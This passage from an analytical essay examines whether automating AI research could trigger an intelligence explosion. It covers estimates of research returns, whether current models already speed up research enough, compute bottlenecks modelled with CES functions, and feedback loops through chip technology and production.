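So far we have assumed that AI does either none of the research or all of it, and that it affects progress only through the number of copies. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition without either assumption, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. The exponent λ is an elasticity, since with λ = 0.6, 1% more researchers make progress about 0.6% faster.

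If one thing affects another through several steps, the elasticities of those steps multiply. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.5%. The loop from algorithms to capability and back then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

This avoids some of the trouble with measuring capability. If we squared every capability score, the first elasticity would double to 1.6 and the second would halve to 0.25, but their product would still be 0.4. We need some scale to estimate the two steps separately, but choosing between these two scales doesn't change the strength of the loop.

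Existing algorithms also affect the discovery of new ones directly, because past discoveries give researchers something to build on but use up easy ideas. In Jones's equation, the strength of this direct loop is 1−β, or 0.5 in the examples above. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the direct loop and the loop through the models add up to more than 1. If the models' loop has a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.9 and growth slows. If models become more useful in research, so that a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.75%, their loop strengthens to 0.6, which raises the total to 1.1, and progress accelerates.

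Full automation with λ = 0.6 fits the same rule. A 1% gain in efficiency provides 1% more AI researchers, who speed up discovery by 0.6%. Adding the direct loop's 0.5 to this 0.6 gives 1.1, the growth exponent from before. But the sum can exceed 1 while people still do some of the work.

It can also fall back below 1, because elasticities change. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one. At first, a 1% gain in that part makes the whole process about 0.5% more efficient. Once the part has become nine times as efficient, it accounts for only a tenth of the remaining cost, and another 1% gain improves the whole by about 0.1%. The loop is then a fifth as strong, even though AI is as good at research as before.

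An algorithm close to its natural limit causes a similar problem. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can come to use the chip at most twice as efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, and expect "growth spurts" as a result.

Other loops run through the economy. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. When chips, data and algorithms all accumulate together, their effects can't simply be added. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition: growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research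 and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. The economic loops can contribute to acceleration even if r is below 1 for software alone, but Cunningham and colleagues expect them to be slower than the loop through algorithms.

### More researchers or better ones?

Jones's equation treats units of research labour as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, if the equation were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to millions of copies of a mediocre AI. If the copies cannot do the hardest parts of the work, running more of them will speed up research less than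 the equation predicts.

Chan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. If numbers cannot replace talent, a more capable model adds more to research than the equation allows for, and the true value of r could be higher. Both arguments can be right, because assuming that numbers can replace talent overstates the value of making AI cheaper to run and understates the value of making it more capable. The direction of the error therefore depends on which kind of progress AI researchers make. In Tadepalli's own model, which separates the two kinds, an explosion requires both to be fast enough because the slower one limits the overall rate.

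The same distinction separates an efficiency explosion from an intelligence explosion. Jones's equation describes only an efficiency explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could switch to working on intelligence whenever that would be more productive. This is a good reason to think the model understates how fast AI research could speed up.

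The feedback loop needs only the abilities that help to find better algorithms, so it is a weaker reason to expect machines that surpass people at everything. One version of Cunningham and colleagues' model separates these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. In that version, the condition for acceleration does not include the broad capabilities.

The equation and the data also use different kinds of efficiency. In L = C × A, A must measure how efficiently a finished model runs, but existing estimates of r for AI research are based on how efficiently developers can train one. More efficient training produces better models, but not necessarily more copies. To use these estimates, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. They call this assumption questionable, and it could make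 the estimate of r too high or too low.

### What if the returns are not constant?

Jones's equation keeps λ and β the same however large the workforce and however advanced the technology. Keeping λ constant leads to extreme predictions. If a company replaced its 2,000 human researchers with 20 million equally good AI researchers, λ = 0.6 would imply progress about 250 times as fast, or a year's worth every day and a half. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year.

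Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls it implausible that each doubling of the workforce would keep speeding up progress by the same proportion, because a project divides into only so many useful tasks that can be done at the same time. If λ falls as the workforce grows, r falls with it, so the standard model overstates the acceleration. Epoch AI still expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

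The value of r must also fall as algorithms approach the best that a given stock of chips can support. At that limit r would be 0, because further research would not help. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are presumably the first species on Earth able to do science, not the most intelligent one possible. If the limit is far away, r could stay above 1 for many doublings, but we could not work out how many just from knowing that r was above 1 when AI took over the research.

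Even without a limit, the exact form of the equation matters. With r above 1, Jones's equation raises the growth rate by a fixed percentage at each doubling of A. If that percentage is 100, for example, successive doublings might take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total never exceeds 24 months. If the growth rate instead rises by a fixed amount each time, the doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and the total grows without bound. Progress keeps accelerating in both cases, but A reaches infinity in finite time only in the first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that measurements over a limited range cannot establish which kind of growth is under way.

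The evidence for constant returns in AI research is mostly indirect. Eth and Davidson rely partly on experience curves, in which the cost of a product such as solar panels falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They consider their formula more plausible than the main alternatives, but acknowledge that an error in it could overturn their analysis.

Finally, the basic equation omits the computing power that researchers use in experiments. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might run short of it. Some past efficiency gains may also have depended on growing compute, and Chan and colleagues expect this to bias historical estimates of r upward for a world in which only the software improves.

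## What do the estimates of those returns show?

Most published estimates of r for software lie between about 0.8 and 1.9. Under full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1, but nearly all of the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it is.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Nobody can observe r directly. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out four ways of inferring it from past growth, and the simplest needs only two numbers. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, Jones's equation gives:

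r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

From 1948 to 2014, for example, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r for the whole economy was about 0.27. A more complex statistical model gave 0.25, and Bloom and colleagues, who assembled the data, estimated about 0.32. If AI research had returns that low, automating it on a fixed stock of chips would produce progress that slowed quickly.

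The method estimates the ratio of λ to β but provides little information about either number alone. US productivity and research effort rose together so closely (their correlation was 0.974) that 67 years of data are only about as useful as 3 for separating λ from β. Even with a good estimate of r, we therefore still wouldn't know how fast any acceleration would be.

Erdil and colleagues also found that the US data could not rule out a λ of 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone believes this, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside the data. Any two growing quantities will give a ratio, whether or not one causes the other, so every estimate that relies on this division has to assume that the research caused the progress.

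### Chess engines and other software

For most software, researchers know only the average rate of improvement over several years. Stockfish, a chess program, is an exception because its developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds. Erdil and colleagues converted these points into efficiency by calculating how much extra computing time would have given the same gain, and found that about 99 points equal a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

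Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, gives an r of 0.83 for chess, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% range is roughly 0.54 to 1.12, so r is probably a little below 1 but could be above it. A test uses computing time as well as a developer's idea, so the figure doesn't reflect only the return on more researchers.

The same team looked at four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (finding the best solution that satisfies a set of constraints) and SAT solvers, which search for values that make a logical formula true. For each field they had a single average growth rate for efficiency, and they measured effort by counting the different authors who published relevant work. They started with a broad range of possible values for r and used the growth rates to narrow it.

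The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but the difference from 1 was not statistically significant in any of them. One data point per field is too few to check whether Jones's equation fits. The measures of efficiency also differ, since the computer vision figure is based on how much computation training takes and the reinforcement learning figure on how much practice a program needs.

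Epoch AI gave more weight to chess, where the data were best. It concluded that the returns to software research are high compared with those in the rest of the economy, but that the evidence for runaway growth from software alone was not strong. It was cautious partly because software and hardware have historically improved together.

Eth and Davidson were more optimistic in 2025, concluding that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. That year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also writing for Forethought, adjusted the existing estimates of r to reach a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers almost every outcome proposed. If λ is 1, an r of 0.4 means that each doubling of efficiency takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, and progress soon fizzles out. At 1.2 each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and at 3.6 it takes 39% less.

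One objection in comments on Forethought's work is that formal models make guesses look more precise than they are. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that derives a date from a single value such as r = 1.2. The objection is weaker against the full range of estimates, which is wide enough to make the uncertainty clear. People who predict an explosion or a fizzle without a model also have to guess how fast ideas get harder to find, and their guess is harder to spot and correct.

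### Counting papers, or counting staff and chips

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using research publications as a stand-in for effort. Their central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues report the 90% ranges. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

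Ho and Whitfill were unhappy with the data. Counting only papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer uses "residual connections", which help engineers train very deep networks, and much of the inspiration for them came from computer vision. But counting every computer vision paper as well would include a lot of work that never helped a language model.

The estimate of r can be above or below 1 depending on how broadly the researcher defines the field. Suppose efficiency grows by 40% a year, the number of researchers in a narrow, young field grows by 50%, and the number in a broader field grows by 25%. Then r is 0.8 with the narrow count and 1.6 with the broad one. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow counts often grow much faster because they start from a low base.

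The output data are hardly better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress, although they suspected that reasoning models had sped it up. Some of their estimates of λ were also implausibly high, at above 1. They hoped that r was more reliable than its two components, which is plausible given how the method works.

They then tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from late 2022 to 2025. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Compute made up roughly two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight, which implies that total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the calculation is:

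r = ln 3 / ln 3.2 ≈ 0.95

This measure leaves out all research done elsewhere. Academic research probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r. The estimate of r depends even more on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess in early 2026, the same calculation would give an r of 2.

These estimates also include growth in compute in the research effort, but in a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows. If labour supplies a third of the effort and can partly make up for scarce compute, the effective value of r falls to a third of the estimate. Even the estimate of 1.9 for language models drops to about 0.6. Ho and Whitfill made this correction, so their high central estimates are not a forecast of an explosion.

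Chan and colleagues give reasons the true value might instead be higher. Most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out gains from post-training and from better software for using tools. Researchers might also find ways to learn more from small experiments, or find improvements that need no experiments at all. Nobody has measured these effects, so we can't say whether they would outweigh a correction for compute.

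Ho and Whitfill concluded that more statistical analysis of the same records would add little and that the field needed experiments. They proposed one to separate the contributions of data and algorithms, as Patel and Han later did for very small models. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. A third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which is expensive because a full test requires enough chips to train a leading model, and few organisations have that many.

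### Has AI already passed the threshold?

The estimates of r are mainly useful for predicting what would happen if AI did all of the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI systems that do part of it probably do not yet speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

The calculation multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

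return to research × gain in capability from better algorithms × gain in research effort from better capability > 1

To estimate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They assumed this rate for effort because the number of researchers and the supply of chips for experiments have each grown about that fast. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

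They based the second number on the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

They had almost no evidence for the last number, so they worked out how large it would have to be. With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles just to keep progress at a steady pace. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so 4.5 extra points of capability have to double research effort:

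ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.154, or about 15% per point

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate what AI has actually contributed, Cunningham and colleagues went back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives:

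ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point

At the threshold rate, 16 points would have made research nearly 12 times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only the engineers' work, which is one of the inputs to research. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as in the estimate for OpenAI, making labour four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

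However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, so it would be a poor guide to the latest models if the effect had risen recently. Suppose AI had added nothing over the first 8 points and then quadrupled productivity over the last 8. The average would still be 9%, but the recent rate would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been increasing, because the improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than those from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

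### Which inputs could change the answer?

The threshold depends on two growth rates that outsiders know only roughly. The table shows how the threshold changes as those rates vary. The fivefold growth in research effort is hypothetical.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
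| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort only triples, the required gain falls below 9%, and AI progress could already be accelerating by itself. But research effort may have begun to grow much faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure because they didn't know how much of total research spending this represented and their estimate of efficiency growth came from an earlier period.

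The figure of 4.5 points per doubling could also be wrong, because the benefits of some algorithms depend on scale, so they may differ from the benefits of adding chips. If doubling algorithmic efficiency added only 3 points, the threshold would rise to 23%.

Another route to the missing number avoids staff surveys. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, an input's share of spending should roughly equal its effect on output: when running AI researchers takes 10% of the budget, 10% more of them should raise research effort by about 1%. Older measurements of how extra training can replace extra computation at run time imply that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies of a model. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two:

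gain in research effort per point = (0.15 to 0.3) × share of research spending that goes on running AI

If companies spend 10% of their budget on running AI researchers, one more point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, they would have to spend about half the budget if the true figure is 3%, and all of it if the figure is 1.5%. This result relies on outdated measurements from two studies with different tasks and models, so it is no firmer than the survey result. Still, it also puts present AI below the threshold unless companies spend far more on running AI researchers than Cunningham and colleagues suppose.

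Companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures.

### Why full automation could give a different answer

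Chan and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, read the evidence as suggesting that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Their claim is about a future in which AI does all of the research, so it does not contradict the 9% calculation. They agree, citing Cunningham and colleagues, that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, and add that newer systems are probably getting close to it. Whitfill co-authored both the calibration and the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use.

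AI currently does only a small part of the research work, so doubling its productivity would not come close to doubling total research effort. Under full automation it would, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for that case are above 1.

"Would not prevent" is a strong reading of those estimates, since two of the three ranges extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the finding relies on limited data and simplified models. They also treat a shortage of compute as a separate obstacle, but when Ho and Whitfill corrected for it, all their central estimates fell below 1. It seems fairer to conclude that diminishing returns alone need not prevent an explosion. The paper is also not an independent check on Eth and Davidson's earlier analysis, since both are co-authors.

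The spending formula gives a rough idea of how much full automation might change. If running AI researchers took up the entire research budget, each ECI point would add 15–30% to research effort. With a return to research of 1, the product of the three numbers would be between about 1 and 2, at or above the threshold. If experiments still took up half of the budget, the product would be between 0.5 and 1.

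The formula counts only gains in capability. Better algorithms can also make AI cheaper to run, so more copies can run, which could push the total over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is weak at present. When METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns on human labour fell much more slowly, and each 1% gain in speed cost an estimated $2,500 or so. As long as agents stop making progress that early, more copies will add little to research.

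## Would a limited supply of computing power stop the loop?

People who do AI research have to test their ideas, and the tests run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% went into experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape any model the company released. If a company automated all of its researchers' thinking but bought no new chips, millions of automated researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people use now.

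The extra researchers would still be useful if thought can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as gas can for coal in a power grid, and complements if it doesn't, as with lorries and drivers. The dispute about compute is mostly about whether research effort and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI research.

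### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Economists often describe such cases with the constant-elasticity (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of research labour by people or AI systems. Each is expressed as a multiple of today's level. The weight α reflects how much compute matters at the start, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if ρ is above 0 and complements if it is below 0.

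Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 analysis with Eth, works through this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gives the two inputs equal weight and keeps compute at today's level. If ρ is −0.2 and research labour grows 1,000-fold, then:

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^(−0.2))^(−5) ≈ 10

Progress becomes about 10 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, its term in the bracket shrinks to 0, which leaves 0.5^(−5), or 32. Even with an unlimited number of perfect researchers, progress could therefore be only 32 times as fast. The table shows the speed-up for three values of ρ.

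| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The three columns are so close with ten times the labour that it would be hard to tell which was right, but they differ greatly with a million times the labour.

Epoch AI had used the value in the left-hand column, which it took from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of US manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of this value for AI research.

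If a shortage of compute puts a ceiling on research effort, nothing offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and progress eventually slows even if r is well above 1. Ho and Whitfill accept this point in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They cut their estimates of r to a third to allow for compute, but that adjustment uses the milder assumption in the right-hand column, under which a shortage of compute weakens the loop without setting a ceiling.

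### Evidence from four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how well cognitive work can replace compute at AI companies. Whitfill and Wu looked at what the companies bought as prices changed. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have shifted heavily towards compute if researchers and compute are good substitutes, but compute per employee should have changed little if they are strong complements.

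The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Their first equation was:

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

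The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, when wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about 380-fold. Compute and researchers would then be strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not cap progress.

The second version starts from the idea that experiments have to grow with the models. A test on a tiny network may have been informative when the best models were small, but may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

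E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training run, x is 1,000. The exact value of x doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays the same over time.

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, researchers and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements, so adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

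The answer reverses because the price of an experiment can rise while the price of compute falls. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training runs become 1,000 times bigger, an experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the largest run costs 100 times more. Companies bought much more compute as the price per unit fell, which suggests that they could switch to it easily. But if the price that matters is the price per experiment, they kept buying compute even as that price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

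Both results rest on rough data. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Some pay figures come from financial statements, but others are from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used in each year.

The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. A news report estimated that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went into experiments. Its size wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but the second version is about whether companies could run more or fewer near-frontier experiments over time, and a constant ratio assumes that the number never changed. Using a constant ratio also puts training compute on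 both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is less impressive than it looks.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on subsets of the data, such as DeepMind alone or the years from 2020, and each version's conclusion stayed the same. But calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to count as complements. With equal weights, that would imply a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's pace, so progress can still accelerate a great deal even with complements.

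The first version has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should have changed σ very little, and it changed σ enormously. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The study is more useful for narrowing the question to whether experiments must keep growing along with the biggest models, which largely determines whether compute stops the loop.

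### Can researchers learn more from the same chips?

Davidson thinks estimates from the rest of the economy are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times as fast.

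Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to 0 when they cover longer periods. Charles Jones offers one possible reason, which is that businesses eventually find new methods that make better use of whatever they have in abundance. Factories may take years to reorganise, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

These are good reasons not to apply a figure from manufacturing to AI, but they leave ρ for AI research unknown. Davidson's case that it is close to 0 relies more on what abundant researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. They could run smaller experiments, for example by testing an idea at a thousandth of full size, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. They could also design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early, make every piece of software run faster, and work on improvements that need little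 compute, such as better tools for existing models. A company needs only one of these routes to work.

For these reasons, Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited, maximally capable researchers would speed up progress by less than 10 times, and he doubts that the limit is below 30 times. Most published values of ρ imply a lower limit than that. His view is an informed guess based on thinking through the possibilities and talking to AI researchers, and he describes the note as rough.

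He also argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson had already pointed out that past algorithmic improvements made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ. The threshold for acceleration then returns to r = 1, and the objection from compute becomes much weaker.

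This reply works only if experiments on models of a given capability stay informative, which they don't in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Better algorithms make the largest training run and the experiments more productive in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change. Davidson objects that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and he sees no sign that it did.

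A reader commenting on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of the same note, reasonably answered that a company whose budget for a model grows from $1 million to $100 million can still spend half of its training compute on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of full size. The number of near-frontier experiments may have fallen worldwide but stayed steady inside the leading companies, where much of the progress happened.

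Large experiments may also matter more than their number suggests. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), the algorithmic improvements that raise capability most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that most past gains came from innovations whose benefits grew with scale. Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore find many improvements but miss one as important as the Transformer.

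### The record since AlexNet

By one estimate in the comments on Davidson's note, the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep learning boom, while research labour had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, researchers would by now have far more compute than they could use.

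Suppose compute and labour mattered equally in 2012 and compute then grew 10,000 times more than labour. With ρ at −0.4, the CES formula implies that 1% more compute would now speed up progress by only about 0.025%, and that a sensible company would spend about 2.5% of its research budget on compute. In fact, compute makes up roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending, and researchers still ask for more.

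Compute also became much cheaper, which explains why companies use more of it per researcher, but not why they spend a larger share of their budgets on it. When one of two complements becomes cheaper, its share of total spending falls. For example, a household that pays less for salt doesn't start spending most of its food budget on salt.

Davidson accepted that the argument counts heavily against the simple formula and moved further towards a ρ above −0.2. He thought it much weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude. Companies have to keep buying more compute just to stop that number from falling, which would explain their large budgets. He guessed that research labour had grown about 100-fold in a decade, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. Even if ρ is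 −0.4, both inputs remain useful after a tenfold change, since 1% more labour would still speed up progress by about 0.3%.

To test this version, the same commenter imagined a company with all of OpenAI's resources but with alien researchers who think ten times more slowly and are at best as good as OpenAI's median employee. Such a company might progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, researchers who were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best, should make progress much faster, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly the human level.

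Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one. A believer in the bottleneck can reply that the slow aliens would have more chips than they could use, while human researchers are already short of them. People may be close to the point where a shortage of chips begins to slow research. That would be a coincidence, but the demand for both researchers and compute suggests that both are scarce today.

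Davidson settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. With those values, a fixed stock of chips has little effect at first but a large effect once research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He tentatively gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite the shortage of chips.

The history since AlexNet is good evidence against a very low ceiling of the simple kind. But we can't tell from it how well research would go with a fixed stock of chips, because the leading companies have never had to work with one. Even the middle column of the table allows a tenfold speed-up from a thousandfold increase in labour, so a real compute bottleneck could still allow a dramatic burst of progress before it slowed the loop.

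### When AI also helps to make chips

If chips limit progress, AI could help supply more. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves everything except the chips, including algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Each factory can then produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and do the mining and transport that those factories depend on.

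They expect AI to automate software first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have direct access to their own data and methods. Chip research would come later, since much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice and the experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

The table gives their rough probabilities that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated the work in each loop.

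| Loop | By itself | Together with the loops above it | Name of the combined explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | Software |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | AI-technology |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | Full-stack |

These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest, because a company can train a new model in months but needs years to build a chip factory.

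The figure for chip technology is based on past data, in which each doubling of research inputs produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. The history of Moore's law gives much the same ratio. But those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so automating only the thinking would achieve less. Chips are also getting closer to physical limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill allow for both factors and still expect more than one doubling of output for each doubling of input.

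The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything that chip production requires, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. The result is steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots' design raises the growth rate. Scarce raw materials could slow this growth, although innovation has usually more than made up for scarcity. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that robots have already taken over all the physical work, which is a much larger achievement than automating AI research.

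An intelligence explosion is therefore possible even if the software loop is too weak to keep accelerating. In one scenario the three consider plausible, software progress surges by about a factor of 1,000 and then slows until AI can speed up the chip industry. In another, progress starts at roughly its 2020–2024 pace, with no early surge, before the combined loops make it extremely fast. Both scenarios are slower than the one Good's argument suggests, and their later gains depend on factories.

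More chips would also ease the shortage of experiments, but only if a company's largest training runs grew more slowly than its supply of chips. If a company gets ten times as many chips and makes its largest runs ten times bigger, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. The larger runs would still produce better models, so the extra compute would improve AI directly even while the shortage of experiments still limited research.

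### Paying for the chips

Better models help companies earn money, which can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this economic loop can run within one company or across the whole economy. They consider it obvious that companies are already expanding this way, which can happen even if AI has no visible effect on national output. But one company can buy more chips by outbidding its rivals, which adds nothing to the world's supply. For the industry as a whole to get more computing power, the money has to pay for new factories and power stations.

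Feedback loops that are too weak to cause acceleration alone can still cause it together. Suppose that 1% more algorithmic efficiency speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.8%, and speeds up chip purchases by 0.3% because the improved models earn more. Suppose also that 1% more chips speeds up further purchases by 0.8% and algorithm discovery by 0.3%. Neither loop would sustain acceleration alone, because 0.8 is below 1. But when efficiency and chips are both 1% higher, each grows 1.1% faster in absolute terms. That is more than the 1% increase in their levels, so their percentage growth rates rise and progress accelerates. If each sped up the other by only 0.1%, the total would be 0.9% and percentage growth would slow.

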